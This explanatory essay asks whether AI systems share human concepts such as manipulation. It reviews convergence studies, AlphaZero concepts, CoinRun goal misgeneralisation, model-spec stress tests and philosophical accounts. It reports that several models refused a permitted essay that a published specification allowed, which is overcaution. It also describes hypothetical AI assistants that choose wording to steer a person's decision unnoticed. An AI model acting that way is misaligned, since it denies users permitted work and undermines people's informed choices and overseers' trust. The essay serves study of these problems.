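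Wentworth doesn't claim that every word has a natural abstraction behind it. When a word lacks one, he would expect people who use it to keep confusing each other, because no two of them have quite the same concept. The dispute over whether a whale is a fish isn't that kind of confusion. Whales share many properties with both fish and mammals, and biologists who can read genes find it more useful for most purposes to group them with mammals. "Manipulation" is more likely to lack a natural abstraction, since people argue about emotional rhetoric even when they know exactly what the speaker said and why. Wentworth also told Filan that his mathematics did not yet deal explicitly with agents, and manipulation is something one agent does to another.

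### Do trained networks converge?

Researchers can look for convergence by comparing how neural networks represent the same items. A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that item. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that different networks' representations are becoming more alike. As vision models and language models get larger, their representations become more similar in which items are close together and which are far apart, even though vision models work from pixels and language models from words. The hypothesis, named by analogy with Plato's ideal forms, is that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

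The evidence came from pictures with matching captions. Researchers find the nearest neighbours of each picture in the vision model and of its caption in the language model, then count how many they share. A stricter comparison uses the similarities between all the items at once, for instance with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Larger networks can score higher on either measure by chance, partly because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match.

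Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, therefore corrected the scores for chance. The overlap between neighbours still grew with model size, but most of the growth in CKA disappeared. They concluded that models converge on which things are near each other but not on an overall picture. By October 2026 this conclusion was in doubt too. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that correcting a best match over many layers can itself remove the growth in CKA, so it is unclear whether models converge globally. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that larger models agree more on how items link together across a whole collection, though they agree much less on exact distances.

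*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It found that average CKA, a measure of how similar two models' internal representations are, was 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between untrained ones. A high score can therefore come from a shared design, before the models have learned anything. The paper also attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and shared data. The two averages alone don't establish this, because the similarity between trained models could come from what they have learned even though it is lower than the similarity between untrained ones.

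Shared training data is still a serious problem for the Platonic reading. These models learned from photographs that people chose to take and sentences that people chose to write. If the models represent dogs similarly, that may be because dogs are a natural grouping or because people photograph and describe them as one. The comparisons also average over large collections of items, so two models could score well and still apply a particular word differently. Both might place a threat closer to a lie than to a joke, but only one might classify the care-home assistant's opening sentence as manipulative.

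*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores cannot determine what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If something inside a network responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, it might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow on a dark night". A second network that responds in the same way would match it perfectly, but the match would not show which interpretation is right. Agreement between networks is still encouraging if the goal is to recognise trees, because there are many other ways to check whether something is a tree. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because people disagree about the cases where a network might be mistaken.

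### Chess ideas that people lacked

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study, found that many human chess concepts could still be read accurately from its network. This is better evidence for natural abstractions than agreement between two models trained on human text, although chess has fixed rules, a single aim and undisputed results.

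The same program also had ideas that people lacked. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, call the machine's knowledge M and human knowledge H, and went looking for M − H, what the machine knows and people don't. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of the game. The researchers took a line of play that it preferred and a line that it rejected, and looked for a vector *v* with few non-zero entries such that

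*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activity at step *t* of the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ its activity at the same step of the rejected one. Such a vector picks out something that is present more strongly in the plan AlphaZero chose. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero was trying to avoid.

Most vectors found this way could be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system play such positions better. To check for novelty, they fed 17,184 positions into the network and compared the activity produced by AlphaZero's games with that produced by grandmasters' games. In two of the late layers, the activity from AlphaZero's games covered more independent directions, and the researchers kept concepts that contained information found only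 in those games. This shows that an idea is missing from a sample of human games, but some player may still have had it.

In one position, most strong players would capture with a rook and press their attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This slow plan relieved the pressure on the king, but it was the only one that kept White's advantage. The researchers found such ideas hard to name without oversimplifying them, so they used examples to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles of the same kind, and finally tried new puzzles.

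All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. It had only four participants and compared them with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The result is also limited as evidence about more capable systems, because the researchers discarded any concept that they could not teach to another AI system. This filter probably removed ideas too strange for a grandmaster to learn.

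The new concepts were additions to human ones, and often combined familiar ideas in ways that broke the usual principles of chess. Someone who wants an AI system not to manipulate people is more worried about the concepts that people have and the machine lacks (H − M). *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on this from a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the network's activity. The classifiers were right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time in early layers and 50 to 65 per cent in a late one.

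Lomasov and colleagues also tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are useless. Accuracy for one concept, a knight on a secure advanced square, fell from 84 to 72 per cent, while accuracy for control of the centre fell by only about four points. They conclude that networks become more alien as they get better at a task, but their main comparison is between early and late layers of one network, not between a weak network and a strong one. A late layer has to produce a move, and it may no longer carry the concept in a readable form because earlier layers have already used it.

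### Having a concept and acting on it

A capable system will probably represent the human concept of manipulation even if it doesn't use that concept to explain how minds work. People complain, sue, change suppliers and write regulations when they think someone has manipulated them, and a system has to model what people will object to in order to predict these reactions. It would also learn where people disagree or have no answer about what counts as manipulation, so its version of the concept would have the same gaps.

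Knowing what people call manipulation doesn't give a system a reason to avoid it. A con man needs an excellent sense of what his victims consider honest. In de Blanc's terms, the concept can appear in the system's model of the world and be absent from its utility function. The care-home assistant could correctly predict that the woman would feel manipulated if she learned why it had begun with her father's garden, and still begin there because she is unlikely to find out.

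According to the 2023 preprint of the AlphaZero study, a network may represent a concept without using it. *Convergence Without Understanding* likewise found that language models agreed most in the layers that process the input, but that this agreement did not extend to their reasoning. The paper compares this to mammal brains, which handle early vision in similar ways but differ much more in how they plan and decide.

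A classifier that reads a concept from a network shows only that the network contains the information. To find out whether the concept affects a system's choices, researchers have to alter the representation and see whether the choices change. In the case of manipulation, a change would not show that the system avoids manipulating people, since a con man would also behave differently if he forgot what makes people suspicious. To test that, researchers would need to take an option the system was about to choose, make the system represent it as manipulative, and check that it drops the option even when it expects nobody to notice.

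## Do today's AI systems extend concepts as people do?

Researchers can test how a system applies a concept by watching it act in cases its training did not cover. The earliest experiments used small game-playing agents trained only on the game. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they start with something close to the concepts people already have. The question for these models is whether they apply those concepts to new cases as people would.

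### Coins, gems and keys

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from a failure of capability, in which the agent would get stuck or die.

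During training, getting the coin and going right earned the same rewards, and the agent learned whichever was apparently easier. A person would probably have guessed that the goal was to get the coin, but only because people know what coins are for.

In other games it is less clear that the agent made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. As with Armstrong's bleggs and rubes, nothing in its training favoured shape over colour. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

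Two components of the CoinRun agent had learned different wrong goals. One chose the agent's moves, and the other estimated how much reward lay ahead. The estimates were highest when the character stood against the end wall, and they did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the character ran through it and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. A developer who had studied only the estimates would have expected the character to stop at the wall.

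Slightly more varied training largely fixed the problem. The agent did much better at pursuing the coin when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later study, repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level and reports that this was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. Both fixes depend on someone realising that the coin's position might matter and knowing which behaviour is right when it changes. To do the same for "manipulation", a developer would need labelled examples in which a speaker foresees the listener's reply exactly, and people do not agree on the labels.

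*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* objects to the term "misgeneralization". Evolution selected our primate ancestors for passing on their genes, and humans later invented condoms. Humans had hardly any concept of genetic fitness, so they were not extending one wrongly. The CoinRun agent may likewise never have had a concept of the coin. If so, the experiment is good evidence that training can fail to instil a concept, but weaker evidence about what happens to a concept that a system already has.

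### Keeping more than one reading

Armstrong wanted a system to generate several readings of its training data before choosing one. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, built image classifiers that do this. They give the example of training pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so that a classifier could succeed by looking only at the background. Their network has several outputs, called heads, which all have to label the training pictures correctly. The heads also receive unlabelled pictures from the new setting, and training pushes their answers on these towards statistical independence. The network minimises

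Σᵢ L(*f*ᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(*f*ᵢ).

L measures a head's errors on the training pictures. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the new pictures, which is zero if one head's answer gives no clue to the other's. R penalizes a head for giving every new picture the same label, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. Lee and colleagues aim for independence rather than just disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would still be relying on the same feature.

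Once the heads make different predictions, a person labels a few of the pictures on which they differ most, and the system keeps the head that best matches those labels. A single labeled picture of a cow in a desert could show whether the labels refer to animals or backgrounds.

The researchers tested this on photographs in which, during training, water birds always appeared against water and land birds against land. The classifier was right 82.4 per cent of the time on the combination of bird and background where it did worst, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ordinary pair of networks without the push towards independence. The method did less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55 per cent. A rival method reached 81.1 per cent when researchers tuned it for that group, but only 40.6 per cent when they tuned it for average accuracy.

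*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, from Aligned AI, a company that Armstrong co-founded, presents a starker case of the ambiguity. In its labelled pictures, smiling people always have the word "HAPPY" written across them, and unsmiling people have "SAD". A program has to produce one classifier for the expressions and another for the words. It also gets unlabelled pictures, some of which show a smiling face with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". When 10 per cent of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched in this way, the company's method scored 0.925. A program can score 0.75 by getting the familiar combinations right and guessing the rest, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. One commenter thought the task was more about clustering than unfamiliar cases, since a program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups and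 derive both classifiers from them.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to the game. The agent trained on the usual levels, then explored, without reward, 50 levels with the coin in random places. From this, the algorithm produced two candidate goals, which amounted to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person looked at a picture typical of each and chose the coin. The agent practised with that goal, and the researchers then tested it on 50,000 new levels.

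| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right and jumps at random | 55.50% |
| Trained in the standard way | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Learns from a person which goal is right | 71.70% |

The first row matters as a baseline because the coin often lies in the character's path. Standard training added less than 4 percentage points to random movement's success rate, whereas a single choice by a person raised the gain to about 16 points. The cautious agent, which pursued both goals at once, also beat the standard one without any human help. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the algorithm could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation, but one game with two candidate goals is weak evidence for that. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders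 cannot easily check the result.

All three methods need examples from the new setting in which the features that used to occur together no longer do. A developer might not have any such examples before an assistant starts talking to users. The methods also rely on a person to say which interpretation is right, which is easy with coins and smiles. Armstrong and colleagues left the problem of having the agent choose for itself to later papers.

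### Which birds are typical?

Language models learn concepts from text in which people have already used the words many times, so they don't have to work out what a coin is from a few levels of a game. In the 1970s, psychologists asked people to rate how typical various things were of a category. People rated robins as very typical birds, and oranges as more typical fruit than squash. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared such ratings, for 1,049 items in 34 categories, with the representations in more than 40 language models.

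The researchers grouped each model's representations of the items by similarity and measured how closely the groups matched people's categories. A score of 0 is the match expected by chance, and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. Size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times larger.

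The models did much worse on typicality. For most of them, the correlation between their representations and people's ratings was below 0.2, so a model could group robins with other birds without representing them as especially typical birds. This could matter in new cases, because people often decide whether a word applies by comparing the case with typical examples, as with Hart's vehicles. A model that classified familiar cases as people do, but represented different examples as typical, might extend the word differently.

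But the evidence for this is indirect. Shani and colleagues examined the numbers inside the models rather than asking the models which birds are typical, which the models might have answered well. The method requires access to those numbers, so the study could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

### Correct definitions and faulty examples

Examiners can test whether a student understands a concept with a few well-chosen questions because people tend to misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such questions are a valid test of an AI system only if its misunderstandings follow human patterns. A set of questions works for people if no human misunderstanding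 of the concept would produce correct answers to all of them. A system has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of the Russian story, if it answers those questions correctly but misjudges whether other examples fit the concept.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the tasks that required them to produce an example and 40 per cent of those that required them to edit one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were shown. (The published rate for classification is 0.55, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.) GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not.

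To see whether the models had a consistent but mistaken concept, the researchers asked each one for an example, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the example was valid. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, and o3-mini less than 2 per cent of the time. In a different test, the models wrote, answered and marked their own questions, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. Some of these failures were marking errors. For example, one model correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer as incorrect.

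Mancoridis and colleagues consider such combinations of answers impossible for a person who understands the concept. They support this claim with examples but did not test people on the same tasks. Many people can explain iambic pentameter and then write a line that doesn't scan, so people may show some of the same gap between defining a concept and applying it. The models tested were all available by mid-2025, and current models may fail at different rates.

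The follow-up *PotARCin* (September 2026) used puzzles in which the solver infers from a few demonstrations how one grid changes into another. Five models had to write the rule as a program, classify examples, generate new ones and work backwards. When a model's program was correct but another of its answers was wrong, that answer fitted the program only 21.1 per cent of the time on one set of puzzles and 17.1 per cent on another. Low percentages are to be expected, because a wrong answer will usually contradict a correct program, but they do confirm that models were still failing to apply rules they had stated correctly.

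### Noticing that a method no longer applies

A system that extends concepts well must also notice when a familiar concept no longer works. Armstrong's story of the small, pale fellow was a single informal test of this. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) provides more systematic evidence, using calculations where a standard method gives the wrong answer because conditions have changed. The researchers counted a model's result on a changed problem only if the model had solved the original, so a failure was unlikely to mean that it could not do the calculation at all.

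Across nine model configurations, the failure rate ranged from 36 per cent for weak models to 3 per cent for strong ones. The hardest traps took a method outside the conditions in which it holds, and the models solved only 42 per cent of these. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations gave exactly the wrong answer that the researchers had predicted from the standard method. Letting a model reason before answering reduced its failures but did not lead it to check whether the method still applied.

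The low rate for the strongest models is good evidence that greater capability helps when the facts determine whether a method applies. Scientists can measure the range in which a formula for river flow is valid, but the range of "manipulation" depends partly on what people want to use the word for. A model could correctly judge whether the formula applies to each river without learning what people want from the word.

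More reasoning can even lead a model to overlook a problem. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models whether altered definitions of technical terms were correct. In 78 cases, both of the models that reasoned before answering accepted a false definition that at least one of the others rejected. In one false definition, a standby component takes over when a failure occurs, with no mention that the failure must be in the primary component. Models that read the definition literally noticed the omission. In some other cases, a reasoning model mentioned the flaw but accepted the definition anyway, apparently because it was confident it knew the term. The researchers acknowledge that people would also find some of the changes hard to spot.

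Models may also fail to detect their own mistakes in unfamiliar settings. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) put them in imaginary worlds with different physical laws, including one where force equals mass times velocity. In 22 of the 30 trials in which a model made a mistake, it then missed the mistake and claimed too much for its work. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but the finding bears on Armstrong's plan for systems to become more cautious as their concepts splinter, because an undetected error would not trigger that caution.

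### Three judges and one set of rules

Developers increasingly write documents, known as model specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that these documents don't settle. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI systems write requests in which two values conflict. In one request, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson.

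Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests. An AI system scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. Most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios. The researchers designed the scenarios to force a choice, so this figure does not estimate how often models disagree in ordinary use. The disagreement also does not prove that the rules were unclear, since the four companies may want their models to behave differently.

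The results for OpenAI's five models are more informative, because one published specification applied to all of them. Three AI judges read it and decided by majority vote whether each response complied. All five models failed or were doubtful in 0.7 per cent of the scenarios where they disagreed least and 9.7 per cent of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues traced many such cases to rules that conflict or allow several readings. The models sometimes agreed with each other but still did not comply. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification includes an instruction to present views from any part of a spectrum of opinion.

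The judges often disagreed as well. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5 per cent and o3 to 35.5 per cent. On average, two judges gave the same verdict about 72 per cent of the time. Judges who objected to 40 per cent of responses at random would agree 52 per cent of the time, so the usual correction for chance gives

κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42,

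where 0 would be chance and 1 perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and put most of them down to different readings of the specification, with few caused by oversight.

In one disagreement about honesty, two judges applied the same rules to the same response but differed over whether an omission can make a true account inaccurate. A parent had asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge o3 found nothing false in it and passed it. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that deliberately leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy.

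Either one AI judge's concept of accuracy diverges from people's, or the case is indeterminate. Human judges would have helped to distinguish the two, but Zhang and colleagues say only that people would also find these readings subjective. Lawyers certainly disagree about what rules mean, and courts have developed methods for choosing between readings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on the legal literature about these methods. AI judges that agree only moderately might therefore agree no less than people do, although a developer who used one of them to train a new model would still pass on its particular reading.

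### Cases without an answer key

Most of these experiments needed someone who knew the right answer. Langosco and colleagues knew what earned the reward, economics students could write true and false examples of a concept in game theory, and a scientist can say when a formula stops working. Nobody can mark an AI system's answer this way on whether the care-home assistant's opening sentence is manipulative. Researchers could ask a panel of people and count how often the system agrees with them, but that would measure agreement with people's first reactions to a case they had never considered. For a plan that people could not follow even with help, like the anteater farms, researchers could not get useful labels at all.

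Researchers could learn a little more by testing models on changes that have already happened. They might train a model only on texts from before the mechanical ventilator, describe a patient whose heart beats but whose brain has stopped working, and ask whether the patient is dead. The model could not have copied the answer that doctors later adopted. But its answer would be hard to score, because doctors chose theirs partly for practical reasons. A model that kept the older meaning of death would disagree with them without being obviously wrong.

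## What becomes of manipulation when a person's replies can be predicted?

Philosophical accounts of manipulation do not settle the care-home case. The accounts conflict, and philosophers have mostly built them from everyday examples, such as a sulking friend or an exaggerating advertiser.

### Reason, trickery and pressure

Most philosophers place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle groups their theories by whether the manipulator bypasses a person's reason, tricks her or pressures her.

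Subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, would be a pure case of bypassing reason, since viewers would buy a drink without thinking about it. Few everyday tactics are like that, so Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a wider account in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Guilt trips are a standard counterexample. A mother who sighs that she will spend Christmas alone may be manipulating her son even though he knows exactly what she is doing.

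On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. Iago does all three to Othello. But people commonly call nagging manipulative, even though a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone deceives nobody.

Nagging better fits the pressure account, on which a manipulator makes it worse for someone to refuse but stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who lets a patient see that he will be upset if she doesn't take a drug. However, a car dealer who keeps a customer looking at the paintwork so that she won't notice the tyres manipulates her without pressuring her. Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate people.

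Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers most examples but doesn't explain why people use one word for both. Noggle answers that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure leads people to act against their better judgement. Michael Klenk focuses instead on the manipulator's attitude, and holds that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method shows those people any reasons. Shlomo Cohen denies that the word has a strict definition. He argues that people see an influence as more manipulative the more it resembles operating a machine. Exploiting a weakness, getting inside someone's head and hiding the method all add to the resemblance.

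### Three truthful explanations

Suppose an AI system that plans a hospital's services proposes closing the night pharmacy and having another site deliver drugs after midnight. A manager has to approve the change. The system has written three explanations, all true, that present the same facts in a different order and with different emphasis. It has predicted how likely she is to approve after reading each one.

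| What the system does | Chance that she approves |
|---|---|
| Begins with the money saved | 90% |
| Goes through the effects ward by ward | 55% |
| Begins with a patient who waits for an urgent drug | 20% |
| Picks one of the three at random | 55% |
| Says nothing, so the proposal lapses | 0% |

A speaker who knows these figures determines the likely answer by choosing which explanation to give. The manager still reads the proposal and makes up her mind, but she is four and a half times as likely to approve when the system begins with the money as when it begins with the patient.

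A scrupulous system might choose at random. The chance of approval is then

(0.90 + 0.55 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.55,

which the system also knows in advance. It no longer decides which explanation she reads, but it has decided which ones are in the draw. If it added a fourth with a predicted approval of 95 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 65 per cent. By giving the original three unequal chances, it could produce any figure between 20 and 90 per cent.

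Silence is also a choice, which here keeps the pharmacy open but would close it under a rule that lets proposals through unless someone objects. The system could give her all three explanations, but one would have to come first. Showing her the table would be more open and might change her answer, but a system able to fill in the table could probably also predict how she would react to seeing it.

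The system has to pick some explanation, but it may still do wrong by picking a particular one. Some defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, argue that such influence isn't wrong because some influence is unavoidable. For example, a surgeon who describes a risk must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and some evidence suggests that patients more often choose an operation when they hear that 90 per cent survive than when they hear that 10 per cent die. Noggle replies that a man on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes.

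The reply relies on the difference between bumping someone by accident and doing it on purpose. The passenger can keep still and leave the bumps to chance, but the hospital system can't leave its effects to chance, because it foresees the effect of everything it could do, including a random draw. It can still choose for different reasons. It might begin with the money because that is the clearest way to explain the plan, expecting her to approve but not trying to get her approval.

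If the system does aim at approval, the philosophical accounts disagree about whether it manipulates her. On the hidden-influence account it does, because she can read every word without knowing why the money came first. It could stop manipulating her by showing her the table, even if she then approved as predicted. On the trickery account, the answer depends on whether the savings deserve so much emphasis. If they do, the explanation that begins with them is good advice, and the one that begins with the patient may be manipulative. Supporters of this account would disagree about a system that sincerely overrated the savings, because some think the emphasis has to be wrong in fact and others think the speaker has to believe it is wrong. On the pressure account, none of the explanations is manipulative, however exact the prediction, because she loses nothing by refusing.

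On Klenk's view, the system manipulated her if it chose the explanation most likely to get a yes without regard to which would best show her the reasons for the change. The same would be true of a system designed to get her approval that chose an explanation at random. For Cohen, the prediction itself would presumably matter, because looking up which words produce a yes is a lot like operating a machine, and more so as the predicted chances approach 0 and 100 per cent.

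These differences matter less among people. A con man typically hides his method, misdirects his victim's attention and doesn't care about her reasons, so he counts as manipulative under several accounts at once. In Armstrong's terms, exact prediction splinters the concept. It separates these features, because a speaker who knows which true sentence will work doesn't need to distort anything.

### Does the concept depend on not knowing?

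Steven Byrnes goes further in his 2026 essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He wants a way to stop AI systems with loosely human-like motives from manipulating people. He concludes that the everyday concept of manipulation won't help, because it belongs to a mistaken picture of how people make decisions.

He begins by arguing that people often treat their own feelings as properties of things, as when they call birthdays exciting. Similarly, when an animal or a person keeps surprising them, they come to think of it as unpredictable by nature. If it still keeps reaching the same result, they say it wants that result. For example, someone watching a man drink coffee can't predict exactly how his hand will move, but can predict that the coffee will reach his mouth.

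People then apply this idea to themselves, imagining a self whose wants cause its actions but have no causes of their own. Explaining a decision by an earlier cause seems to take away some of the person's freedom, and the better the explanation predicts the decision, the more freedom it seems to take away. Byrnes says he might feel partly like a puppet of the hormone his empty stomach releases.

On this view, whether someone has been manipulated depends on where the chain of causes behind their act begins. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to what Bob wanted. If Ahmed presses it knowing what it does, they trace it back only to Ahmed.

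But Ahmed's wants have causes too, including his biology, his circumstances and what other people have told him. Someone who knows little about these causes can treat his decision as if nothing had caused it. A system that models him well will account for what led to the decision, including the effect of its own words. Byrnes concludes that the better a system can model someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether it is manipulating him. He compares this to writing code for a user interface, where the programmer has no notion of letting the code decide for itself.

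Suppose the system's predictions in the hospital case improved to 100, 100 and 0 per cent. The manager's answer would then depend entirely on which explanation the system gave her. Tracing the causes of her answer would always lead back to the system's choice, whether it had meant to inform her or to get its way.

Byrnes adds that the word "manipulation" expresses disapproval. People tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. Those who become good at changing other people's minds usually make full use of the skill, and think of what they do as inspiration or leadership. He fears that an AI system with a goal of its own would do the same, gradually changing what people want while regarding its influence as helpful advice.

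Byrnes considers the objection that people manage well enough with a mistaken picture. The moon seems to follow a person walking at night, but that wouldn't stop him from working at NASA. He replies that at NASA he would calculate with physics and ignore the impression. A system that planned its conversations with an accurate model of the listener might likewise ignore the everyday picture, and the concept of manipulation along with it.

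One remedy would be a system that gives people relevant information without aiming to make them want any particular thing. Byrnes thinks this fits everyday intuitions well. He rejects it because he most needs AI systems to explain new and difficult ideas, and he doubts that a system could do this without aiming to make people understand. Beliefs affect wants, so a system that influences what people believe also influences what they want. The hospital system could partly separate the two by choosing the explanation that gave the manager the best grasp of the facts, whether or not it made her more likely to approve. This would rule out a confusing explanation that won her approval, but it would not help if she understood all three explanations equally well.

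In a comment on the essay, Wentworth argued that any general intelligence must already contain some form of non-manipulation, because it solves large problems by splitting them into smaller ones. If the part working on one problem could take over the parts working on others, the system would never finish anything complicated. Byrnes replied that human minds don't have such separate parts. A person drying a sweater before going out still has the evening in mind, so doesn't ruin the sweater in a hot dryer. Wentworth answered that people do get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for. He admitted that his argument doesn't show what the natural form of non-manipulation would be. It is also unclear how the argument would apply to the hospital, because the parts of one mind serve a shared goal, while the manager hasn't yet decided what she wants.

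### Prediction without control

Byrnes's account of the everyday concept is partly a psychological claim, and experiments on free will are relevant to it. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, asked people about a future brain scanner that predicts every decision perfectly. Most people thought someone wearing it could still act freely, unless the story also allowed scientists to manipulate her. The results were similar when the story stressed that the mind is physical, and when mind-readers made the predictions instead.

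In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson describe a study about a hypothetical woman, Jill, who wears a brain scanner for a month. Scientists predict everything she does, including her attempts to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they cannot alter her brain activity. Of 122 students, 91 per cent agreed that she voted for governor of her own free will. In another version, the scientists can change her decisions without her knowledge. When they did so, 80 per cent of 166 participants said she lacked free will. When they had this power but didn't use it, 74 per cent still thought she voted freely.

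Nahmias and Thompson suggest that people deny responsibility when they think something caused an act without involving the person's own reasons. When scientists merely predicted what Jill did, only 21 per cent agreed that her reasons had no effect, compared with 59 per cent when the scientists altered her vote. If this is how people think, then to recognise manipulation they need to know whether someone has bypassed her reasons, not whether her will is uncaused. A better model of her could help to show that.

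The challenge came from Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), who suspected in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics* that participants had not really accepted the perfect predictions. In their version, 94 per cent affirmed Jill's free will when the scientists only predicted her vote, and everyone denied it when the scientists controlled her vote. But most of those who affirmed it also gave answers that Rose and colleagues take the story to rule out. Sixty-nine per cent said she could still have voted differently after the brain activity that predicted her vote had occurred, and 84 per cent said she could have changed her mind once she became aware of how she was going to vote.

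The effect was weaker in a story about pressing a button with the left or right hand, where the corresponding figures were 24 and 62 per cent. "Could have" is also ambiguous, since it may mean only that Jill would have acted differently if she had wanted to, which is consistent with perfect prediction. Another experiment made that reading harder to adopt by asking whether someone with exactly the same brain activity could still decide to use the other hand. Average agreement was 5.2 on a seven-point scale, with 4 as neutral.

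These results support Byrnes's claim that people tend to imagine decisions as undetermined. They don't show that people would stop believing in free will if they fully accepted perfect prediction, since many participants seem not to have accepted it. Rose and colleagues expect the everyday view to persist alongside the science, much as people who accept evolution still tend to see purpose in nature. An AI system might not hold such conflicting views.

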